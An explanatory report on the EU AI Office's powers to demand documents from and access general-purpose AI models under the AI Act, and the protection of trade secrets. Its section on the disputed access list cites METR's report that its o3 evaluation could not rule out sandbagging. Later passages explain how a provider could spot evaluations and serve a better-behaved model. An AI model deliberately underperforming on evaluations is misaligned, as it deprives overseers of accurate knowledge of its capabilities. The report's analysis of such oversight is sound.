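# The EU AI Office's powers to access general-purpose AI models and its duty to protect business secrets

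## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the office that enforces them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers systems ranging from chatbots to border-control software. Chapter V deals with general-purpose AI models, which many other products are built on, such as those developed by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these models through its AI Office. The Office can require the developers to hand over documents and to give it access to the models for evaluation. Much of what it may see is secret and valuable, and the Act requires the Commission to protect it.

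### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The European Commission explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A website chatbot, for example, is a system that uses a language model to write its replies. Under the definition the Commission quotes, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and if other developers can build it into many kinds of product.

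Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses the amount of computation spent on training as a rule of thumb. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large body of data takes about that much computation. The rules may still exclude a model above the threshold if it lacks generality, or cover one below it if it is versatile. The guidelines behind this figure are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

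Extra duties apply to a smaller group of models because of "systemic risk". The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* ties this risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the models.

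The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to enter this group. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if the model's training used more than 10^25 operations in total, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for a general-purpose model. The second is for the Commission to designate the model because it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from independent scientific advisers.

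A company can challenge the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when it tells the company so. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

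Training computation is a crude measure of a model's capability, because a better algorithm can achieve the same capability with less computation. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when advances in algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. Designation is how the Commission can cover a highly capable model below that threshold, so it matters more as training becomes more efficient.

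### Who the provider is, and why location does not matter

The duties fall on the "provider", which is any person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of this definition in full. A firm that builds an app on somebody else's model is not the provider of that model, and a firm that adapts a model usually isn't either. The Commission treats the adapter as a provider only if the change used more than a third of the original training computation, and even then the adapter has to document only the change.

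The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly. It includes offering a model as a download, through a cloud service or through an API (an interface through which outsiders send inputs to a model and receive outputs without seeing its internals). It also includes supplying a model inside another product, or running one internally where this is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A Californian developer that sells API access to customers in France is a provider under the Act even if it has no office or server in Europe, and it must appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

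### The AI Office and the bodies around it

The European Commission created the AI Office within its own structure, not as an independent agency. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The Office's decisions are legally the Commission's, so a company that disputes one is in dispute with the Commission.

The Office has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, and only some of them supervise models. One unit deals with AI safety and another with regulation and compliance, while others promote robotics, innovation or the use of AI in health. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit in charge of models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose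 models by 2030. Staff numbers may matter more here than for a regulator that mostly reads paperwork, because evaluating a frontier model takes specialists whom the developers also want to hire.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, made the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of those within very large online platforms and search engines (European Commission, *Article 75*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) also gives the Office new powers over those systems, including inspections of business premises, and a right to "adequate resources", without specifying an amount. It does not change the articles on model providers' duties, access to models, confidentiality or fines.

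The Office works with two advisory bodies. The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states, coordinates the national authorities and advises on policy. The scientific panel consists of independent experts, who can send the Office a "qualified alert" when they see a systemic risk. This alert can lead to a designation.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside it, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. The Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. This can include secrets about the model, which the national authority, like the Office, must keep confidential.

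### What providers must do

The Office checks whether providers meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the Office on request. It must also inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

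The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice translates these broad duties into specific measures. Independent experts submitted the Code to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs can use the Code to show that it complies, while one that does not must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Christoph wrote that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, and that Meta was the most prominent company that had not. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

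The preamble to the Digital Omnibus notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and that signing one creates no presumption of compliance. A formal European standard would create that presumption. A signatory can still face questions about whether it follows the code, and the evidence may be in material it shares with no one.

### What a developer keeps secret

A frontier developer protects several different things, and the harm from losing each one is different. The AI Act does not specify how serious each loss would be. The harms listed in the table are inferred from what a thief, a rival or a careless reader could do with each item.

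| What is secret | What it consists of | What its loss would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up the trained model | Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for its training, and can retrain it to strip out its safeguards. The developer cannot call a copy back. |
| Source code | The programs that train the model and run it for customers | Rivals gain engineering work that took years, and attackers can look for flaws. The code alone does not yield the trained model. |
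| Training data and methods | The selection and mixture of data, the order of training steps, the settings that worked | Rivals skip the failed experiments. Owners of the data may find grounds for a lawsuit or a higher price. |
| Internal test results | Records of what the model can do and where its safeguards fail | People who want to misuse the model learn which attacks work. Test questions lose their value once later models have trained on them. |
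| Security measures | The defences around weights, servers and staff accounts | Theft of everything else becomes easier. |

Some of this damage is repairable. A developer can change its defences, write new tests and fix the weakness that an old test exposed. It cannot undo the theft of its weights, although their commercial value falls as newer models overtake them. To steal a frontier model's weights, somebody has to move a very large file out of the developer's computers. A training method may fit on a page, and a person who has read and understood it takes that knowledge to their next job, so an inspection regime that stops files from leaving can still fail to protect training methods.

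The Commission can ask for nearly everything in the table. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it seek access to source code, weights and the hosting infrastructure, and the documentation under Article 53 covers training and test results. But Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the model against theft, and every additional person or machine with access to the weights makes that harder.

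The inventory differs between developers. A developer that publishes its weights has no secrets left to protect in the first row, though it may guard its data and training methods as closely as any other. For all providers, the published summary of training content also discloses a small part of the third row, without revealing the recipe.

### From duties to powers

The duties took effect a year before the powers to enforce them. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025 for models placed on the market from that date on. They have until 2 August 2027 for models placed on the market earlier. The later deadline covers only those older models, so a company that has released a new model since August 2025 must already comply for that one.

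During the first year, the Office relied on cooperation. It received information from providers and held informal talks with them about how they assess and reduce risks, which the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The Office promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to compel answers, obtain access to models, require changes, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed in a note to clients that the Digital Omnibus had postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but not the start of these powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the Commission published the implementing regulation, which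 lays down the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines, on 21 July and that it entered into force on 10 August 2026. The detailed procedure therefore did not apply during the first eight days of the Commission's powers.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, informal dialogues remain the "first tool of choice" despite the change in law, and the Office expected to intensify them after 2 August. The formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office therefore has wide discretion over when to use them, but providers now know that refusing an informal request can lead to a formal demand.

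## Requests for documents and information

The AI Office usually first contacts a provider informally, through a technical compliance dialogue. The AI Act has no separate article on these dialogues, and a provider can decline to answer questions in them without breaking any rule.

The first year of talks had mixed results. In March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's remark that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information. They hesitated even over the summary of training content, which the Act already required them to publish for new models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that information requests would "become mandatory" from August.

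Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act (European Commission, *Article 91*).

### Before the request

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it sends a request, but the provider has no right to one.

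Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, as does an information request. The outer limit is normally ten years, plus any time the case spends before the EU's courts. The regulation's list of steps that restart the period does not include informal talks, but the list is not exhaustive.

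The Commission does not have to open proceedings before it requests documents or information under Article 91. It also does not need to suspect a breach, because the purpose of a request is to assess compliance.

### What a request must state and who must answer

A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum time for replying, but the implementing regulation requires the Commission to weigh the interests of those concerned against the needs of the investigation when it sets a deadline. The Commission may extend the deadline if the company asks in time and gives good reasons.

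The provider must send its answer electronically with a qualified electronic signature. The answer counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, so a provider that sends it just before the deadline risks missing the deadline. A file that will not open, contains malware or has an unverifiable signature does not count as received, though the Commission must tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem.

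The provider or its representative in the EU must answer, acting through people with legal authority to speak for the company. Lawyers may send the answer, but their client remains fully responsible for its content. For a developer outside Europe, Article 54 of the Act requires the representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, so the Office has somebody in the EU to ask.

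Article 91 covers only providers, so the Commission cannot use it to question the cloud company that hosts a model, the outside firm that tested the model or an engineer who has left the provider. In competition cases, the Commission can question any company, including customers and rivals of the one under investigation, and compare the answers. Firms may also dispute whether they are providers. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects litigation over how the Commission identifies providers case by case.

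The Commission can fine a provider for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. Suppose the Office asks for all tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the provider sends ten reports in which the model failed but leaves out an eleventh in which it succeeded, its answer is incomplete, even if every page is accurate. If it sends results from an earlier version of the model without saying so, its answer is misleading.

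According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office has set up a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. It can check providers' answers against the information it receives this way. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

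### What the provider must already have on file

Much of what the Office can ask for should exist before the request arrives. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum content of the technical documentation. For every general-purpose model it includes:

- the model's architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, licence and permitted uses;
- the training methods and the main design choices, with the reasons for them;
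- the type and origin of the data, and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it;
- the computation used in training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also document in detail how they evaluated the model and what they found, any adversarial testing, and later changes such as fine-tuning (further training that adjusts the model's behaviour).

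Annex XI requires extensive information about a developer's training methods, including the reasons for design choices, which may be what a rival would most like to read. It does not require source code or weights. How much detail the provider must give is less clear, because the Annex ties the information to the model's size and risk profile. A short description and a full account of the methods could both arguably meet the same requirement, and the Office can use Article 91 to request the detail that a short description leaves out.

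Companies that have signed the Code of Practice and have a systemic-risk model also write a safety and security framework and a model report. The framework sets out which risks the company tests for, what level of risk it accepts and which safeguards it applies at each level. The model report describes how the company applied the framework to one model, including the tests, their results and why the company considered the model safe enough to release. Signatories have promised to give the Office both documents without waiting for a request. The framework is due within five business days of the company confirming it, and the report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market.

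A formal request to a signatory is therefore more likely to seek the evidence behind these documents, such as raw test records. A company that has not signed sends no such reports, so the Office has to ask for the basic material as well, which is one practical reason non-signatories can expect more information requests. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that they may also face more requests for access to their models.

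### What else the Commission can ask for

The phrase "any additional information" has no list attached to it. It can cover documents not written for a regulator, such as internal messages about a release date, the minutes of a safety committee, server logs from an incident or a contract with an outside tester. It can also cover new explanations that the company has to write.

The text limits requests to information that is "necessary" for assessing compliance. On a literal reading, this limit applies only to the additional information, so the Commission may request documentation under Articles 53 and 55 simply because the provider must have it.

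Article 91 contains no exception for business secrets. A provider asked to describe its training data must do so even if the description is valuable, and must rely on the Commission's duty to keep it confidential.

The wording of Article 91 doesn't rule out the Commission demanding a copy of a model's weights, since a file of numbers could count as information. But Article 92 deals separately with access to models, so a provider would have a good argument that the Commission had used the wrong power.

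The implementing regulation also covers real-time or near real-time information that a provider shares through an API. The Commission decides how the sharing works and how long it lasts, and may first invite the provider to propose another method. The regulation does not specify what information would be shared this way. It could include figures on misuse of a model after release, which would let the Commission supervise the model continuously instead of relying on a single answer.

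### Requests that begin with the scientific panel

The scientific panel cannot request information from a company itself, but it can send the Commission a "duly substantiated" request to do so. The Commission may then issue an information request if access is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. Under the 2025 regulation that governs the panel, the AI Office assesses whether to issue the information request (Springlex's copy, *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*).

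The panel can use these requests to investigate a concern before it has enough evidence for a formal alert. For example, if several members suspect from published results that a model can help design a pathogen, they can ask the Office to obtain the developer's unpublished tests.

Article 91 mistakenly refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)". That paragraph deals with how the Commission selects the experts, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). A court would probably read the reference as Article 68(3), since the intended meaning is plain.

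### Limits from competition law

The Commission has demanded information from companies in competition cases since the 1960s, and companies have often challenged these demands in court. The resulting judgments are the best available guide to how far Article 91 reaches. No court has yet ruled on that article, so how the judgments will apply to AI providers is uncertain.

Competition law also limits the Commission to "necessary" information. The courts ask whether the Commission could reasonably suppose that the information would help it decide whether the suspected infringement took place. The Commission has to explain what it suspects so that the courts can check this. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016) the Court of Justice annulled a decision requiring a German cement maker to answer a very long questionnaire, because the explanation was too brief and vague for the company to judge why the Commission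 needed the answers.

The principle should carry over, since Article 91 uses the same word and requires a statement of purpose. But it will probably protect AI providers less than companies in cartel investigations, where a judge can measure each question against a suspected infringement. The purpose of an AI Act request can be as broad as checking whether a company protects its model against theft, and almost any question about the company's security helps with that. A provider may do better to argue that a request is disproportionate, for example because the Office has asked for every security log when a description and a sample would be enough.

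A second limit comes from *Orkem* (1989), in which a French chemical company challenged the Commission's questions about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to state facts and hand over existing documents, even if they help prove its guilt, but not to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement, which the Commission has to prove. The Court struck out questions that in effect asked the company to confess to the purpose of its dealings with competitors.

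Under *Orkem*, the Office could ask when a company finished testing a model for cyberattack skills, what the results were and who saw them. It could not require the company to explain why it released the model without an adequate risk assessment, because the company could not answer directly without admitting that the assessment was inadequate. This protection seems very likely to apply under the AI Act, because the Court based it on the rights of the defence, a general principle of EU law, and the Act's fines are large enough to trigger that principle.

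The protection against forced admissions in *Orkem* may help an AI developer less than a cartel member. It does not cover existing documents, and the AI Act and the Code require developers to write down their risk assessments, whereas cartels try to leave no records. The Office can fairly ask a provider that has not signed the Code to explain its methods, but a judge would have to decide when that explanation becomes a forced admission.

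In *AM & S* (1982), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not read communications between a company and its lawyer if they serve the company's defence and the lawyer is independent and entitled to practise in a member state. *Akzo Nobel* (2010) confirmed that communications with in-house lawyers are not protected, even if those lawyers belong to a bar. The Court reasoned that an employee, whatever professional rules apply, is less able than an outside lawyer to resist the employer's wishes.

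This gap is serious for American developers. If a Californian company's legal department wrote a memo on whether its training on pirated books was lawful, the memo would normally be privileged in the United States. Under the EU rule, the Commission could demand it, and could also demand similar advice from an outside firm if none of the lawyers involved could practise in the EU. The privilege is also a general principle, so it should apply under the AI Act with the same gaps. In a 2022 case about Belgian tax rules, the Court has since protected legal advice more broadly under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a provider might use that judgment to argue for a wider privilege.

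The newest limit concerns the handling of very large collections of documents. In 2020 the Commission, which was investigating Facebook (now Meta), ordered it to produce internal documents containing certain search terms. Facebook objected that the search would also return documents containing employees' medical details and private family matters. The President of the General Court suspended the order for sensitive personal documents until the two sides had a safer procedure. Under that procedure, Facebook would place these documents in a virtual data room, where a small number of investigators could read them with an equal number of Facebook's lawyers present. Only relevant documents would go on the Commission's file. The General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to the amended order in 2023, and Meta appealed.

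The data room is the limit least certain to carry over to the AI Office's requests, because the judge designed it for one dispute and to protect employees' privacy, not trade secrets. The implementing regulation does not mention data rooms for information requests and provides for companies to send their documents in. Still, nothing prevents a provider from proposing one, and it would suit some AI secrets well, because letting two officials read a training method under supervision is less risky than placing a copy on a Commission server.

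### The first round, August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

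Virkkunen described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. On copyright, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of training content or had not replied to informal questions.

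The answers about theft will be sensitive because full replies will describe how companies protect the weights of several frontier models. The Commission will hold these descriptions together, so an attacker who gained access to them would learn where to begin an attack on each company.

Press accounts differ on which companies received which questions. Euractiv reported that some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions and that, separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and training. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on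 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, but did not name them. These accounts are consistent if all the companies received questions about copyright and transparency and only those with the most advanced models received the full set on safety. Mätzler's description of additional questions also suggests this division, but the Commission has not confirmed it.

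The Commission has also not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. Virkkunen likewise told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission says it is in contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

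Before the powers took effect, Christoph had suggested that the Office instead send requests to every signatory of the Code to set a common baseline. The Office's choice means less paperwork for cooperative companies and less reading for the Office, where only about 40 people work on AI safety. However, a company in dialogue may give its information without a deadline and without the warning about fines that a formal request must contain. If the company leaves something out, the Commission will find the omission harder to punish. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents.

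The title of the August letters also raises a legal question, because "simple request" is a term of art in competition law. Under those rules, a company may leave a simple request unanswered without penalty, though it must not give a false answer, and the Commission needs a formal decision to compel a reply. Article 91 makes no such distinction and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Yet Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request if a company did not reply, and that only then would the company risk a fine for not replying. If the Commission does treat the first letter as voluntary, a provider may find it hard to challenge that letter in court, since EU courts review only acts with binding effects. The protection in *Orkem* would not help at that stage either, because it applies to answers that the Commission compels.

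## How the Commission obtains access to a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test a model directly, instead of relying on what its provider writes about it. Either the AI Office or independent experts appointed by the Commission run the evaluation, and the provider must give them access to the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the law provides for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" and leaves the details to an implementing act. The implementing regulation of July 2026 supplies those details and lists many more things the Commission may ask for.

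### The two grounds for an evaluation

The Office may evaluate a model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level.

The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, but the Office must first request information and can demand access only if what it receives is "insufficient". Suppose a newspaper suspects that a provider trained a model on the newspaper's archive. If the provider's published summary of training content does not mention the archive and its written answers do not settle the question, the Office could test whether the model reproduces the newspaper's articles. Article 92 does not define "insufficient", so the provider could argue that the Office should have asked more questions before demanding access.

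Information that a company gives the Office informally, in a technical compliance dialogue, is not gathered under Article 91, so the Office would probably have to send a formal request before it could evaluate the company's model on the compliance ground. The Commission did not send its August requests to some of the companies it was already talking to, which could delay an evaluation of their models for compliance.

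On the systemic-risk ground, the Office needs neither an earlier request for information nor a suspected breach, but it can use this ground only for models with systemic risk. Article 92 provides for an evaluation "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, so the Office can also act without an alert. The alert must concern a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel must also describe the facts and give its reasons, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Because the Office can evaluate the most capable models without asking for information first, the rule that it must ask first mainly protects providers of less capable models.

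### Consultation and dialogue

The Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model on either ground. The Board cannot veto the evaluation, but the consultation gives the 27 member states advance notice. France, for example, would know in advance about an evaluation of a model from Mistral, a French company.

The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests access, as it may before it requests information. Under Article 92, the dialogue covers the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks, and its other procedures for reducing those risks. Both sides have more reason to want a dialogue before an access request than before an information request. The Office can find out which model versions and internal tools exist, so that it knows what to ask for, and the provider can argue that a narrower form of access would answer the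 Office's question.

### What the access decision must specify

Article 92 uses the word "request" for access, while the European Commission's implementing regulation uses "decision". A provider can challenge a decision before the EU's General Court, whereas the legal status of the August letters is uncertain. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so the provider would have to ask the court's president for a suspension, as Facebook did in the dispute over search terms. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that providers had no way to contest the terms of access before having to comply. The final regulation does not add one, so an application to the court is the only formal route.

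The access decision must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. Article 91 requires an information request to state its purpose but does not mention reasons. The Court of Justice annulled the demand for information in *HeidelbergCement* because it explained too little, so a vaguely reasoned access decision would also risk annulment.

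The implementing regulation requires the decision to specify the means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may also set minimum performance requirements, including for latency (the delay before the model replies) and throughput (how many requests the model can handle in a given time). Without such requirements, a provider could formally comply and still make an evaluation impossible. At one request a minute, a test with 100,000 prompts would take more than two months.

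A separate rule prohibits technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. It could apply to a filter that blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model, if the evaluators need to test the model without it. It could also apply to a system that automatically suspends accounts for asking such questions, or to contract terms that forbid evaluators to report their findings. The word "materially" leaves room for ordinary security steps such as identity checks.

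The provider must give access without undue delay and within the deadline. The Commission can extend the deadline, as with an information request, but it must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. The regulation does not specify how long access should last, but the Commission can set a duration as one of the conditions in its decision. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) had asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk, because independent evaluators broadly agree that more time produces more thorough tests.

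Uuk also wanted the regulation to state that the Commission can test a model both with its safeguards and in a version from before the developer added them. Testing only the released version may miss abilities that the safeguards conceal. The final text does not mention versions, but it requires the provider to give the Commission access to every element of the model needed for the evaluation. The Commission could argue that an earlier version is one of those elements, though a provider might reply that it is a different model.

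### The kinds of access

The implementing regulation lists the following kinds of access:

- access through an API, which is what ordinary business customers have;
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define but which probably means using the model through the provider's own tools;
- access to source code;
- access to model weights;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
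- access to inspect and modify the "system state" during interaction with the model, for example to read the values it computes while it answers, or to change them and see how the answer changes;
- all levels of access that the provider grants to its employees.

Access may include, "but is not limited to", everything the company's employees have, so the Commission could ask for a form of access that nobody in the company uses. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". For example, an API is enough to check whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, while finding out whether a model is hiding an ability may require much more access.

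Evaluators could access a model's weights without receiving a copy, by running their tests on the provider's own machines and taking away only the results. The regulation neither requires nor forbids handing over a copy, so the conditions in each decision will determine whether the weights leave the provider's computers. That may matter more for the provider's security than whether weights are on the list at all.

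### The dispute over the list

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The draft already provided for the same kinds of access. Two industry associations objected to most of them: BSA (2026), which represents software companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet firms.

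Both argued that the list went further than Article 92. This objection is serious because, under EU law, an implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but may not extend it. A provider could raise the objection in court to challenge an access decision.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of access. BSA wanted the Commission to delete source code from the list, but Article 92 names source code, so deleting it from the regulation would have changed little. Article 92 does not mention weights, but it gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A model consists largely of its weights, so a court would probably accept them as covered. Hosting infrastructure is harder to bring under that wording because a data centre is not part of a model.

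CCIA Europe also wanted API access to come first, with deeper access as a last resort. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 74(13), national authorities may see the source code of such a system only if they need it to assess the system, and only after tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Article 92 does not include these conditions, so it is difficult to argue that lawmakers meant them to apply to models.

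Even so, the Commission cannot simply choose the deepest access. CCIA Europe pointed to Article 78(2), under which authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. EU law's general principle of proportionality has a similar effect. If the Commission could answer its question through an API, it would have trouble justifying a demand for the model's weights.

BSA's practical arguments against compulsory access to weights are stronger than its legal ones. It argued that such access conflicts with the strict control regulators otherwise expect developers to keep over weights, and that governments with less respect for the rule of law could cite the EU's example to demand the same access. It also noted that the Code of Practice does not require signatories to give evaluators weights, and lets them offer an API, testing on the company's premises or secure hardware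 instead. BSA proposed that evaluators work in secure environments where the developer keeps custody of the model. The final regulation allows the Commission to accept such an arrangement but does not require it to.

Uuk defended the list as a step towards rigorous testing that would also reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Commission may ask for. His main example was METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that it could not rule out that the model had deliberately performed below its ability. It also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. According to Uuk, METR lacked access to the model's internal reasoning. A developer can show testers that reasoning without giving them the weights, so the example shows that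 testers need more access than a customer has, but not that they need the weights.

BSA also pointed out that many providers run their models on cloud companies' servers and may have no right to let the Commission into those data centres. Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of unrelated organisations may be running it. The association asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to what the provider owns or controls, and to create a separate procedure for approaching hosting companies, but the final text does neither. Article 92 binds only the provider and its representative, so the Commission still cannot compel a cloud company to open its servers, and a fine on a provider for failing to open them would be hard to defend. Published weights cause fewer difficulties because the Commission can download them.

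BSA also feared that the word "modify" would let officials alter a model that customers were using. The draft referred awkwardly to access "to inspect and modify system state interaction with the model". The final version refers to modifying the system state "during interaction with the model", which fits a change within a test session better than a change to the public service, but it does not expressly exclude changing the public service.

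### Disabled logs and hidden tests

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Logs typically show who used a system and when, and may include the user's inputs and the model's outputs.

A regulator has good reasons to keep its test questions from the developer. A developer that can read the questions could train the model to answer them well, or block them one by one, without repairing the weakness they expose. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. The questions would also reveal what the Commission suspects. Some tests are worth keeping secret because they contain dangerous material or because the Office wants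 to reuse them on another company's model.

Uuk called the power to have logs disabled proportionate because it stops providers from watching the tests and adapting the model's behaviour. The industry associations wanted the power removed. BSA argued that Article 92 provides no basis for it and that, without logs, a provider cannot verify that the Commission used its access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe argued that disabling logs conflicts with the duty in Article 55 to protect models against attack, and possibly with rules enforced by data protection, cybersecurity and financial authorities.

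The arguments for and against logging evaluators' activity are each right about a different kind of access. When evaluators send prompts through an API, the developer can learn a lot about the tests from a record of those prompts, and keeping it adds little to the security of the weights. When evaluators can reach the weights themselves, the security team relies on logs to notice a theft. Without logs, the developer might never find out that an attacker had taken over an evaluator's account and stolen the weights.

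The Commission's tests can stay hidden from the provider without leaving the model's weights unprotected if the provider stops recording the content of the tests but continues to record logins and file transfers. BSA suggested a similar arrangement, in which both sides agree on a logging protocol in advance, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled testing environments. The regulation requires neither. But it allows the Commission to have logs disabled only "to the extent necessary", and a provider could argue that hiding the tests never requires disabling the monitoring of access to the weights. The article on access does not require the Commission to keep its own record while the provider's logs are off.

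Disabling logs can hide the Commission's questions from a provider, but not the fact that an evaluation is under way, because the provider has to know which sessions to stop recording. A dishonest provider could then connect the evaluators to a better-behaved version of the model. The Office could guard against this by running some of the same tests through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers.

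### What changed between the draft and the final text

The differences below are based on the draft wording that PPC Land quoted and the summary in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the decision | Technical means, components and conditions | Adds tools and a time limit |
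| Link to the purpose | No test in the article on access, according to BSA | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Employee-level access | "All levels of access granted to employees" | The same, with the words "but is not limited to" |
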